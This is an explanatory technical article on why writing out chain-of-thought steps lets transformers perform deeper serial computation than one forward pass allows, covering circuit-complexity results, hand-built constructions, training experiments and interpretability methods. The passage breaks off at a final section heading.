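# How written reasoning steps extend the computation a transformer can do in one forward pass

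## Why one forward pass has limited depth and what a written token adds

A large language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of a word from a fixed vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000 entries. Nearly all current models are transformers, neural networks that send every token through the same stack of layers and turn the last layer's output into a probability for each possible next token. One run through the stack is a forward pass. After each pass, the software draws a token from those probabilities (called sampling), adds it to the end of the text and starts the next pass.

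Every forward pass uses the same number of layers, which limits how many operations it can do in sequence. This matters for problems with high serial depth, which require a long chain of operations where each one needs the result of the one before. Models do better on many such problems when they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought (CoT), before the answer. This is partly because the next pass can start from the result of a written step.

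### How information moves through the layers

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, which each layer then updates. The vector at one token position after a given layer is called a hidden state. The state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ is usually written $h_i^{\ell}$, where $h_i^{0}$ is the starting vector and $L$ is the number of layers.

Each layer has an attention part, which collects information from the current position and earlier ones, and a feedforward part, which then works on every position separately. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, describe two channels by which information gets from one position to another. The attention channel is

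$$h_i^{\ell} \rightarrow h_j^{\ell+1}, \quad i \le j.$$

It carries information to later tokens, and it always goes up one layer in the process. The other channel runs through the sampled token:

$$h_i^{L} \rightarrow p_i \rightarrow x_{i+1} \rightarrow h_{i+1}^{0}.$$

Here $p_i$ denotes the probabilities and $x_{i+1}$ the token the software draws from them. In an ordinary transformer, only this token carries a result from the last layer back to the first.

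A longer prompt does not let a transformer compute a longer chain of dependent steps in one forward pass, because each step from one token to the next uses up a layer. If token 48 has a result after layer 10, token 49 can use it in layer 11, and token 50 can use token 49's result in layer 12. The chain ends after $L$ layers, no matter how many tokens the text has. The deep states of earlier tokens stay in memory while the model generates text, but the lower layers of a new token cannot read them. Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, pointed out this waste early on.

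He, Fan and colleagues (2026) make the same argument in terms of circuits in *Ceiling of a Task*: a longer input makes the computation wider but not deeper, while generating $T$ tokens puts the information through $T$ passes in a row. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) treats each intermediate token as a kind of recurrent state, and proofs about what fixed-depth models can and cannot solve build on this idea. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to AI safety in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, arguing that any sufficiently long chain of serial reasoning in a transformer has to pass through written text, where a monitor can read it.

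### A worked example

Yu (2024), in *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, tested models on small problems like this one:

```
E=8;
D=E-5;
C=D+2;
B=C+5;
A=B-1;
```

The question asks for A. The five values are 8, 3, 5, 10 and 9, so four operations separate E from A. Imagine a model with six layers that needs two layers for each addition or subtraction. (Real models have many more layers; the two that Yu probed have 32 and 80.)

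Suppose this model works through the lines in order. Layers 1 and 2 produce D=3. Layers 3 and 4 read the 3 and produce C=5, and layers 5 and 6 produce B=10. The last subtraction would need layers 7 and 8, which the model doesn't have, so it has to predict the answer when it has only just computed B. Spreading the work over the tokens of the prompt doesn't help, because the tokens in the line for C can only read D's value after layer 2, and those in the line for B can only read C's value after layer 4.

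Now suppose the model writes D=3 and C=5 before it answers. Once written, the 3 enters the first layer of the next pass as ordinary input. The model then computes C in two layers and writes that value too. To get the answer, it computes B in layers 1 and 2 and A in layers 3 and 4, which leaves two layers unused.

One written value would be enough. If an operation takes $c$ layers, a pass through $L$ layers can do $m = \lfloor L/c \rfloor$ operations in a row, and a chain of $k$ operations needs $\lceil k/m \rceil$ passes. With $L=6$, $c=2$ and $k=4$, that is two passes. I made up the number of layers per operation for this example. It is hard to determine for a real model, where even the definition of a layer is debatable.

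The example assumes that a model follows the lines one by one, but it doesn't have to. A is 8−5+2+5−1, so a model could add the numbers in pairs and finish in six layers, computing 8−5 and 2+5 in the first two, 3+7 in the next two, and 10−1 in the last two. Only the shortest method available to the model has to fit within its layers, so the number of lines in the problem can overstate how deep the problem is. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on multi-step reasoning, describes similar behavior in models that treat arithmetic steps as if their order did not matter, and whose performance collapses when the premises come in random order.

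Conditional statements prevent this shortcut. In 2020, Fan and colleagues gave small transformers programs of 100 random statements, including increments, decrements and conditionals such as "if x is 4, add 1 to y". No model can process the conditionals in parallel, because the effect of each depends on the current value of a variable. With three variables, a four-layer transformer got 33.7% right, and doubling the layers raised this to 47.4%. When the researchers changed the architecture so that every layer could read a mix of all layers' states from earlier tokens, accuracy rose to 99.1%. They attributed the original model's errors to each update pushing a variable's value one layer higher until the model loses it.

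With five variables, though, the eight-layer transformer scored lower than the four-layer one (29.1% against 37.5%), while the rewired model reached 92.6%. The number of layers alone cannot explain that drop, because a model also has to learn to use its layers. The path argument only sets an upper limit on what they can compute.

### What a written token carries

Writing a token lets the model run through its layers again, but the token carries much less information than a hidden state can hold. Choosing one entry from a vocabulary of size $|V|$ conveys at most $\log_2 |V|$ bits. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) analyses several model designs, including one with a vocabulary of 151,936 and hidden states of 2,048 numbers. A token from that vocabulary conveys at most about 17.2 bits. At 16 bits per number, one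 hidden state takes up 32,768 bits, roughly 1,900 times as much, though a model may use only part of that storage for useful information.

For the arithmetic above, the difference hardly matters, because a value between 0 and 19 needs fewer than five bits. It matters more when the last hidden state holds a half-finished result or a second candidate answer, because only the sampled token is fed back to the first layer. Attention can still carry traces of the lost information to later tokens, but only in higher layers, so the model may have to compute the same thing again. But a chain of thought has many tokens, and all of them stay available to later steps. Rounding each result to a definite token may also stop small errors from building up over a long calculation.

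That last point comes from *Show Your Work* by Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021). They attributed the poor arithmetic of models at the time partly to having to answer in one forward pass, and trained models to write intermediate results on a "scratchpad". In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got large models to write such steps without training them to, by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. When the models wrote dots in place of the steps, they did about as well as with no steps at all.

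### Four conditions to keep apart

Experiments on unwritten reasoning compare models under different conditions, which are not named consistently. The table describes four of these conditions, using the six-layer model from the example.

| Condition | What happens before the answer | How a last-layer result returns to the first layer | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | The model writes no steps | It has no way back | Stops at B |
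| Chain of thought | The model writes steps as ordinary tokens | As a sampled token | Reaches A |
| Implicit chain of thought | The model writes no steps, but training has taught it to carry them out across its layers | It has no way back | Stops at B, unless training finds a shorter method |
| Continuous thought | The model feeds a hidden state back in as the next input | As a full vector | Reaches A |

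A direct answer and an implicit chain of thought look the same from the outside, but they come from different training. One recipe that Yu examined starts with a model that writes its steps and gradually removes those steps during fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task). This can change how well the model uses its layers but doesn't add more.

Continuous thought, like an implicit chain of thought, has no readable steps, so the literature often groups the two together. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), defines implicit reasoning to include both. This grouping is unhelpful for questions about depth, because each continuous thought starts again at the first layer, while an implicit chain of thought does not. Brown-Cohen and colleagues draw layers from bottom to top and tokens from left to right. In their diagram, an unwritten path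 through an ordinary transformer can go up or right. Continuous thought also lets the path go down, so the depth of unreadable computation grows with the number of thoughts.

Some newer designs pass results from deeper layers back to earlier ones within the network itself. In *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026), for instance, each layer at a new token can use results from the same depth or deeper at the previous token. The six-layer limit does not apply to such a model.

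### Finding steps that the model does not write

When a model answers directly, researchers can look for its intermediate steps only in its hidden states. They mostly use four methods to do this.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one quantity from hidden states. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) trained a separate probe for every combination of token position, layer and variable. Each probe multiplies the hidden state by a matrix of weights, adds a constant for each digit and picks the digit with the highest score. They used 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing, with no arithmetic expression in both sets, so that a probe could not succeed by memorising sums. In the six-layer example, a probe for C should start to work at layer 4. The drawback of probes is that researchers have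 to decide in advance what to look for.

The logit lens needs no training. It takes a hidden state from the middle of the stack and applies the model's own output layer to it, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

$$p_i^{\ell} = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U h_i^{\ell}),$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix that turns a last-layer state into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a list of likely tokens. It becomes much less accurate in early layers, whose states are not yet in the form that the output layer expects.

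*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method that uses the model to translate hidden states into words. Researchers copy a hidden state from one prompt and insert it in place of X in another, such as "Tell me facts about X". The model then continues the text. Applied to the last token of "Alexander the Great", the method gave "Great Britain" in the earliest layers, then "the Great Depression", and only later the Macedonian king. Ghandeharioun and colleagues caution that the layers after the insertion go on computing, so some of the output may not have been in the hidden state.

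Activation patching tests whether a hidden state affects the output. An experimenter runs the model on two versions of the example, one where C is 5 and one where C is 7. They copy a hidden state from the second run into the same place in the first and let the pass finish. If the answer changes from 9 to 11, the model was using the value of C at that point.

Only activation patching shows that a model uses a value. Probes, the logit lens and Patchscopes show that a value is decodable, but a decodable value can play no part in the model's answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses. Similarly, a probe on layer 6 of the six-layer model would easily find B=10, but no layer remains that could subtract 1 from it.

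Experiments show that the information a probe can decode from a hidden state can differ from the information the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares hidden-state features that only a probe relies on with features that both the probe and the model rely on. Removing the shared features changed the model's output substantially more often. A model can also use information that probes barely detect. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports middle-layer states from which probes could recover little about the count, although patching those states flipped the prediction. In the final layer, probes read the count well from the objects' states, but patching those states no longer had an effect.

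A failed probe is weak evidence that a step did not happen, since the value may be there in a form that a linear classifier cannot read. Patching can show that a state matters without showing what the state contains. Kudo and colleagues used both methods, with probes to find where each value became readable and interventions to check whether the final answer depended on it.

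## What has been proved about transformers with and without written steps

In the arithmetic example, a model could take a shortcut by adding the numbers in pairs. To prove that a problem needs more steps than one forward pass can do, researchers have to rule out every shortcut, including those nobody has thought of. They do this by comparing transformers with Boolean circuits, whose limits complexity theorists have studied since the 1980s.

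### Circuit depth and four complexity classes

A Boolean circuit passes bits through gates such as AND, OR and NOT until a final gate gives the answer. The circuit's size is how many gates it has in total, and its depth is how many of them lie on the longest route from any input to the answer. This is the serial depth of the computation when each operation is a gate.

Each circuit takes inputs of one fixed length, so solving a problem for inputs of every length requires a family of circuits, one for each length $n$. Complexity classes sort problems by how fast the circuits have to grow with $n$. In the first three classes below, the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^3$.

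| Class | What its problems require | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Circuits whose depth stays the same for every $n$. Gates can take any number of inputs | Adding two numbers |
| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1 and so make counting possible | Parity (whether a string has an odd number of 1s) |
| NC1 | Circuits whose depth grows in proportion to $\log n$. Gates take at most two inputs | Composing a list of permutations of five objects |
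| P | An algorithm whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$ | Working out the output of any given circuit |

Each class contains the ones above it (for P, this assumes that a single algorithm can generate the whole family of circuits). Theorists have proved that AC0 is smaller than TC0, since AC0 circuits cannot compute parity. Nobody has proved that TC0 is smaller than NC1, or even smaller than P, although most theorists believe both.

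### What a direct answer can compute

A forward pass resembles a circuit of fixed depth because it has a fixed number of layers, and attention can read any number of earlier tokens at once, much as a large gate can read many inputs. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, 2023) proves that every problem a transformer can answer without written steps is in TC0, assuming that the numbers inside the model have about $\log n$ bits of precision for a prompt of $n$ tokens. That is enough precision to number the positions in the prompt and to average over all of them.

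Real models use a fixed number of bits, often 16. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved a tighter limit for this case. If the model rounds after every addition, as computers do, it can only solve problems in AC0 when it answers directly, because rounding eventually makes its counts wrong. They argue, for example, that Llama 2 cannot spread its attention evenly over 257 tokens, because its 16-bit number format has no value between 256 and 258.

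A few written steps don't raise either limit. Suppose the input has 1,024 bits and the model writes 10 more before it answers. There are only 1,024 possible chains of 10 bits, so a circuit can check all of them in parallel and keep the one in which every bit matches what the model would have written. The depth stays constant and the size grows by a factor of about $n$. The same argument works for any number of steps proportional to $\log n$.

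### One written token per gate

Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed precision can solve any problem that has circuits of size $T$ if it writes roughly $T$ tokens. Two layers are enough. Their proof builds a model that writes the output of one gate at a time.

Take a circuit with two inputs and three gates:

```
x3 = NOT x1
x4 = x2 AND x3
x5 = NOT x4
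```

Each gate needs the result of the one before it. The model's position encodings, vectors that mark each token's place in the text, contain the circuit's wiring. The encoding at position 3, for example, records that the next gate is an AND gate and that its inputs are tokens 2 and 3.

In the first layer, an attention head fetches the value of the gate's first input. It does this by comparing the binary number of the token it wants with the binary number of every earlier position, and only an exact match gets any weight. The second layer fetches the other input in the same way, and its feedforward part computes the gate:

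$$F(a,b,c) = \mathrm{relu}(1-a-c) + \mathrm{relu}(a+b+c-2).$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the two inputs, $c$ is 0 for a NOT gate and 1 for an AND gate, and relu replaces negative numbers with 0. With $c=0$ the formula gives $1-a$, whatever $b$ is. With $c=1$ it gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. For the inputs $x_1=0$ and $x_2=1$, the three passes go as follows.

| Pass | Starts from | Next gate | Values fetched | Token written |
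|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x_2$ | NOT $x_1$ | 0 | $x_3=1$ |
| 2 | $x_3$ | $x_2$ AND $x_3$ | 1 and 1 | $x_4=1$ |
| 3 | $x_4$ | NOT $x_4$ | 1 | $x_5=0$ |

A circuit with a thousand gates in a row would need a thousand tokens but no extra layers. The hidden states must get slightly larger because they store positions in binary. This example takes 15 numbers per state.

The construction is inefficient because it uses a token for every gate, even for gates that could be computed in parallel. It also needs different position encodings for each input length, so it does not give a single model that works for all lengths.

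### How many steps add how much power

Merrill and Sabharwal avoided that second drawback in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* by using a single transformer for inputs of every length. Their transformer simulates a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes one cell of a tape at a time, by writing one token for each step of the machine.

Memory is the difficult part, because to read a cell, an attention head has to find the token that last wrote to it. Attention computes averages, so a count $x$ comes out as $x/i$ at position $i$, and equal counts look different at different positions. Layer normalization, a standard transformer operation that rescales a vector to a fixed length, solves this. The vectors $(x/i,\ 1/i,\ -x/i,\ -1/i)$ and $(x,\ 1,\ -x,\ -1)$ point in the same direction, so they become identical after rescaling. Two rescaled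 vectors have an inner product of exactly 1 only if their counts are equal, so the head can look for that match.

The resulting power depends on how the number of steps grows with the input:

- With about $\log n$ steps, the model can only solve problems that an ordinary computer could solve with a working memory of about $\log n$ bits. Merrill and Sabharwal knew of no concrete reasoning problem for which so few steps would help.
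- With about $n$ steps, it can simulate any finite-state machine. Such a machine has a fixed set of states and moves from one to another as it reads each symbol, like a turnstile that locks and unlocks. If TC0 differs from NC1, no transformer can do this for all such machines with direct answers.
- With about $n^2$ steps, it can decide whether a path leads from one point to another in a network of one-way links.
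- With any polynomial number of steps, it can solve exactly the problems in P.

These positive results assume a slightly unusual transformer. It splits attention evenly among the tokens with the highest score, prevents a token from attending to itself, and can normalize a chosen part of the hidden state at each layer. The upper limits hold without those assumptions.

Earlier in 2023, Feng and colleagues showed in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* that written steps let a transformer solve a problem in modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders) that it probably cannot solve without them. They made a similar argument for dynamic programming, as *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) recounts. Dynamic programming solves a problem by filling in a table whose entries depend on earlier entries. For instance, to find the fewest single-letter edits that turn one word into another,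 an algorithm computes the answer for every pair of beginnings of the two words, and each entry follows from three of its neighbors. A model that writes out the table only has to do one small calculation per entry.

### Composing permutations of five objects

Suppose five cups numbered 1 to 5 stand in a row, and each instruction in a list rearranges them in turn. Swapping the first two cups and then the second and third gives the order 2, 3, 1, 4, 5. Doing the swaps in the opposite order gives 3, 1, 2, 4, 5. Because the order of the instructions matters, counting how often each one occurs is not enough to find the final arrangement.

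The permutations must stay in order, but they can be grouped in any way. A model can combine permutations 1 and 2 while it combines 3 and 4, and then combine the two results. For a list of 1,024 permutations, working from left to right takes 1,023 compositions in sequence. Combining adjacent pairs takes 512 compositions in the first round, 256 in the second and so on, which makes 10 rounds in total, and doubling the list adds one more round.

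The limit on direct answers therefore concerns growth with input length. If a composition took three layers, a model with 32 layers could do the ten rounds for 1,024 permutations but not the eleven for 2,048. If the tree is the best method, any fixed number of layers is too few for a long enough list. A model that writes the current arrangement after each instruction needs to do at most one composition per pass.

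No one knows whether fixed-depth circuits have a better method than the tree, and this is the open question of whether TC0 equals NC1. David Barrington proved in 1986 that any problem in NC1 can be translated into a list of permutations of five objects, so a fixed-depth threshold circuit that composed such lists could solve everything in NC1. Order also matters when composing permutations of three or four objects, but that task breaks down into a fixed number of counting problems, which TC0 circuits can solve. This breakdown doesn't work for five objects.

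Li and colleagues trained small transformers on this task from scratch, varying the number of layers. Without a chain of thought, accuracy was mostly around 20%, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5. Only the models that wrote the partial results learned the task well.

A chain also gives a model more to learn from, which could have explained the gap by itself. Li and colleagues therefore trained other models to predict the same partial results at earlier positions, without letting them write the results and read them back. Those models also failed on permutations. Shallow models trained this way did well on lists of moderate length for addition modulo 7, which is in TC0. In another task, models had to square a number repeatedly and keep the remainder after division by a prime below 1,000. Models without a chain struggled to learn this, while models with a chain needed only a single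 layer. A run with a chain counted only if the model predicted every token of the chain correctly.

In 2026, He and colleagues measured the effect of depth more closely. They used A5, the group of 60 permutations of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce, so a random guess is right 1 time in 60. Models that answered directly were still given the correct running product at every position during training. Their accuracy collapsed at a list length of 16 with two layers and at 64 with four layers, but with eight layers it was still 88.6% at 64.

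He and colleagues also measured how far into the list each model kept the running product correct. Two layers managed about 8 permutations, four about 30 and eight about 110. A model that worked strictly from left to right should only double its reach when its layers double. These models came close to quadrupling it, which suggests that they combine some permutations in parallel. (The longest lists had 128 permutations, which may have held back the last figure.)

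Four-layer models that wrote out the running product answered correctly at every length up to 128. When the researchers replaced the finished chain with filler tokens, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to chance level, between 1.5% and 1.9%.

### What the theorems assume

For models with $\log n$ bits of precision, the claim that direct answers cannot handle permutations of five objects rests on the assumption that TC0 is smaller than NC1. If the two classes are equal, some fixed-depth circuit could compose lists of permutations of any length. No such assumption is needed for models with a fixed number of bits. Li and colleagues place these models' direct answers in AC0, where parity is provably impossible, and a chain of thought makes parity easy. But that limit matters only at lengths where the model's numbers are too coarse for counting. Li and colleagues note that the sequences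 in their experiments were too short for this, and that the 16-bit numbers behaved more like numbers with $\log n$ bits.

The class results also describe the worst case. If a problem lies outside TC0, every fixed-depth model gets some inputs wrong, but it could still get nearly all inputs right. He and colleagues instead proved a result about average accuracy. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any fixed-depth circuit of polynomial size can reach on it. They proved that, however a model was trained, its accuracy cannot stay above this ceiling if its chain is replaced with something that doesn't depend on the chain's content.

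A related theorem limits the model's accuracy when a fixed-depth circuit can imitate its chains. If the distribution of the circuit's chains differs from that of the model's by at most $\eta$ (the largest gap in the probability they give to any set of chains), the model's accuracy with its real chain exceeds the ceiling by at most $\eta$. So a model that does much better than the ceiling must be writing chains that no fixed-depth computation can closely imitate.

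For A5, He and colleagues give an upper bound on accuracy that approaches chance as lists grow long. This bound also has to rest on an unproved separation between complexity classes. Composing elements of A5 is an NC1 problem, so a proof without assumptions that TC0 circuits cannot beat chance would show that TC0 and NC1 differ.

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) needs no such assumptions. In its task, the prompt contains tables for $L$ functions, which the model has to apply one after another. The tables appear in reverse order, starting with the last function to be applied. The prompt ends with a query that supplies an extra input for each step after the first. The tokens that hold the functions come before the query and cannot attend to it, so the model cannot combine two steps at those tokens and has to do so at the tokens at the end.

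Chen and colleagues proved that $L$ layers fail at this task when

$$Hdp \le n^{2^{-4L}},$$

where $H$ is the number of attention heads per layer, $d$ the size of each head, $p$ the number of bits per number and $n$ the length of the prompt. One more layer makes the task easy, as does a chain of $L$ written steps, even for a model with a single layer.

The theorem doesn't rely on an unproved conjecture, but it doesn't apply to prompts of realistic length. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, solved the inequality for $n$, which gives $n = (Hdp)^{2^{4L}}$. For Qwen-2.5-7B, with 28 layers and $Hdp = 57{,}344$, the theorem guarantees failure only for prompts of at least about $10^{10^{34.4}}$ tokens. For Qwen-2.5-32B, with 64 layers, the threshold is about $10^{10^{77.8}}$. Even for a single layer as wide as those of the 7B model, it is about $10^{76}$ tokens.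 Real models have trouble with far shorter inputs, so the bound is very loose.

Kurtulush still used the theory to predict where chains of thought should help. In tests of three models, writing steps raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points on the math benchmarks GSM8K and MATH, which he labeled P-complete (among the hardest problems in P). On MMLU and ARC-Challenge, which mostly test knowledge and which he labeled TC0, the gains were 0 to 4.6 points.

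The results fit the idea that a transformer's layers limit how much it can compute in one forward pass, but they don't follow from the theorems. Complexity classes describe how the computation a problem requires grows with the problem's size, while a GSM8K question takes between two and eight steps. Kurtulush calls the labels heuristic, and when another language model independently assigned the underlying problem types, agreement was low (a Cohen's kappa of 0.29, against a target of 0.7).

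### Solutions that training does not find

Most of these theorems are about whether suitable weights exist, and training may never reach them. Parity is the standard example. It is in TC0, and researchers have constructed transformers that compute it directly, yet ordinary training fails on long strings. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, explain this with a result by Hahn and Rofin from 2024 about sensitivity. The sensitivity of a function at an input $x$ is the number of bits that change the answer when flipped:

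$$s(f,x) = \left|\{\, i : f(x) \neq f(x^{\oplus i}) \,\}\right|,$$

where $x^{\oplus i}$ is $x$ with bit $i$ flipped. For parity, every bit changes the answer, so a string of length $N$ has sensitivity $N$. Hahn and Rofin showed that a transformer can only represent such functions with weights so finely tuned that a tiny change ruins them, and training rarely settles on weights like that. If the model writes the parity of each longer and longer beginning of the string, every step depends on only a few tokens and the problem becomes learnable.

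He and colleagues found a similar gap with another group of 60 elements, A4×Z5. The order of multiplication matters in this group, but fixed-depth circuits can still compute the product, so the ceiling on accuracy is 100%. At length 128, models without a chain reached only 25%, the score a model would get by computing the part of the answer that doesn't depend on order and guessing the rest.

They also shortened the chain on A5 by having models write only every $k$-th running product. Accuracy stayed at chance with every shortened chain. The limit on depth can hardly explain this for small $k$, since four layers can track about 30 permutations in a single pass and should manage the two required when $k = 2$. A failure of training seems more likely.

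The same caution applies to the test of Qwen3, a family of open-weight language models, on A5 problems phrased in words. With its full chain, the 32-billion-parameter model got 62% right on lists of four permutations and 29% on lists of eight. Without a chain, no model in the family exceeded 3% on lists of 4 to 16. But a small trained transformer with two layers can easily handle four permutations, and the Qwen3 models did equally badly on the two groups whose ceiling is 100%. The Qwen3 models also had to look up the effect of each rotation in a long description, which made their task harder. These scores show that the models need their chains, but for reasons other than the depth theorem.

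### How many written steps are necessary

The construction by Li and colleagues shows that one token per gate is enough, but a cleverer chain might be much shorter. Lower limits on the length of a chain are rare, as *Reasoning about Reasoning* notes. One is in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024), which shows that composing functions repeatedly takes a chain with a length of at least the order of $\sqrt{N}$. Amiri and colleagues went further and found limits for four problems that hold for any fixed number of layers and need no unproved conjecture:

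| Problem | Steps that any chain needs, up to a constant factor | Length of a chain that works |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of $N$ bits | $N$ | $N$ |
| Multiplying two $N$-bit numbers | $N$ | $N \log N$ |
| Median of $N$ numbers | $N$ | $N$ |
| Finding a path in a network with $V$ points and $E$ links | $E \log V$ | $E \log V$ |

For multiplication, the usual school method would take about $N^2$ steps. The shorter chain uses the Fourier transform.

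The proofs assume hard attention, in which each head reads only the token with the highest score. For any such model, one can set some of the input bits so that they draw the heads' attention, leaving each hidden state dependent on at most a constant number $c$ of the unset bits. Setting another $c \cdot H \cdot L$ bits, for $H$ heads and $L$ layers, is then enough to determine one written token. If the chain is much shorter than the input, one can determine every token in it, including the answer, while most of the input is still unset. A model that computes parity therefore can't use such a short chain, because any unset bit could still change the answer.

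For any problem that a finite-state machine can solve, a hard-attention transformer therefore either can answer without written steps or needs a number of steps that grows in proportion to the length of the input.

Amiri and colleagues trained models on strings of up to 500 bits to write only every $k$-th partial parity. The models succeeded up to a $k$ of about 3, which is consistent with the theorem, since it allows a chain to be shorter by a constant factor. For the median, skipping every other step already caused some failures. On networks of 5 to 35 points, models without a chain did no better than chance on all but the smallest, while models with the full chain were always right.

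Hard attention is a substantial restriction, though. Ordinary attention can average over many tokens and therefore count, which in principle lets a transformer compute parity directly. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether a model with another form of attention could learn to solve any of these problems with a much shorter chain. Their limits also describe only the worst case, so typical inputs might need fewer steps.

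### Depth that grows with the input

Adding layers is an alternative to writing steps, and is more efficient for problems with a tree-like solution. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) studied transformers that repeat a block of layers more times for longer inputs. If the number of repetitions grows as $\log n$, where $n$ is the input length, such a model can simulate any finite-state machine and decide whether two points in a network are connected. Under the usual complexity conjectures, a chain of thought would need more than $\log n$ steps to do the same, and a model that grew only in width would have to grow faster than any polynomial.

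The result also applies to ordinary models, because a fixed number of layers is enough up to some input length. By the paper's calculation, 32 layers can simulate any finite-state machine on strings of up to 107 symbols and handle networks of up to 128 points. With 80 layers, the limits are about 440,000 symbols and 2.1 billion points. Each doubling of the maximum string length takes four more layers, so the extra 48 layers allow 12 doublings.

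Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth*, had found the same pattern in a lookup task. The model finds the previous occurrence of the current token, reads the token that followed it, and repeats this $k$ times. A transformer of modest size needs a number of layers proportional to $\log k$, and that many is enough. The model can compute where two lookups lead from each token, then combine these results to find where four lead, then eight. Chen and colleagues' task needs a layer for every step because the query comes at the end of the prompt, which prevents this doubling. For connectivity in networks, Sanford and colleagues' proof that logarithmic depth is close to the minimum depends on a conjecture about parallel computing.

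The layer counts in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* come from weights that Merrill and Sabharwal designed by hand, and a trained model may use a solution that needs fewer layers. A finite-state machine with 60 states can compose elements of A5, so their construction covers this task, using 32 layers for a list of 107 elements. The models that He and colleagues trained tracked about 110 elements with eight layers.

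## Small transformers whose step-by-step circuits have been traced

Training doesn't always find the solutions that the proofs construct, so researchers also train very small transformers on one artificial task and work out the role of each part. They use "circuit" to mean a group of attention heads and feedforward parts that carry out a computation together, not a network of Boolean gates.

Small transformers can use written steps in different ways. One model writes down each intermediate result and computes the next from it. Another writes out a path through a tree, but finds each node on the path by searching again from the goal.

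### The iteration head

Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, trained transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer on tasks where each new input changes a state. In their polynomial task, the new state is the previous state times the next input, plus 1, modulo $m$ (the remainder after division by $m$):

$$s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod m.$$

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) later used the task to study continuous thoughts, and the example here follows its setup, with $m=50$ and the first state equal to the first input. With the inputs 7, 3 and 4, the first state is 7, the second is 7×3+1=22, and the third is 22×4+1=89, which is 39 modulo 50. Swapping the last two inputs would give 38, so a model must take their order into account. Cabannes and colleagues used $m=11$ and started from a state of 0, but the circuit works the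 same way.

The model reads the inputs, then a token that marks the end of the input, and then writes the states one after another. If the inputs are at positions 1 to 3, the end marker is at position 4 and the written states go to positions 5, 6 and 7. To write the third state, the pass starts from the token 22 at position 6:

1. The attention head in layer 1 finds the end marker and copies its position, 4. The hidden state still contains the token 22 and its position, because each layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it.
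2. The feedforward part of layer 1 works out which input comes next: 6−4+1=3.
3. The attention head in layer 2 finds position 3 and copies the input there, which is 4.
4. The feedforward part of layer 2 computes 22×4+1 modulo 50, and the model writes 39.

| Pass starts from | Its position | Input to fetch | Value fetched | State written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End marker | 4 | 4−4+1=1 | 7 | 7 |
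| 7 | 5 | 5−4+1=2 | 3 | 22 |
| 22 | 6 | 6−4+1=3 | 4 | 39 |

In this circuit, attention fetches only the end marker's position and the matching input. It doesn't need to find the last written state, because the forward pass starts from that token. Pan and colleagues' survey describes the iteration head differently, as a head that attends to the model's own earlier output.

The method resembles the one Li and colleagues built by hand for Boolean gates. Cabannes and colleagues also worked out their circuit on paper, but then looked for it in models that had learned the task from examples. In a model trained on parity, the first head attended to the end marker and the second to the matching input. These attention patterns hardly changed with the input values.

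Cabannes and colleagues confirmed that the model depends on these two connections. Accuracy stayed perfect when they removed all the other attention connections, but fell almost to chance when they removed either the first head's focus on the end marker or the second head's focus on the matching input.

They also tested which part computes the update by taking a model that had learned to copy its input and retraining only the feedforward part of layer 2 on parity. The model reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 20 epochs (passes through the training data). The attention heads didn't need retraining because both tasks require finding the next input.

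This reuse can make training faster. A model trained first on the polynomial task for 200 epochs learned parity in under 300 epochs in total, compared with about 1,000 for a model trained only on parity. Cabannes and colleagues suspect that parity is slow to learn because it has many possible solutions, which pull the weights in different directions during training.

The iteration head is one of several solutions that training can find. Subtracting positions was difficult for models with small hidden states, so some of them stored each input together with the one before it, and the second head only had to attend to every other position. A one-layer transformer also learned to write correct chains for parity, and it must have used a different circuit. With hidden states of 32 numbers, models did better on parity for up to 32 inputs by answering directly than by writing steps, since adding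 up the ones was easier than subtracting positions. On the polynomial task, both the written steps and the second layer clearly helped.

Even there, a model could in principle take a shortcut. Multiplying by 3 and adding 1, then multiplying by 4 and adding 1, is the same as multiplying by 12 and adding 5. A deeper model could therefore combine the inputs in pairs, as with the permutations in the previous section.

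### Climbing a tree from the goal

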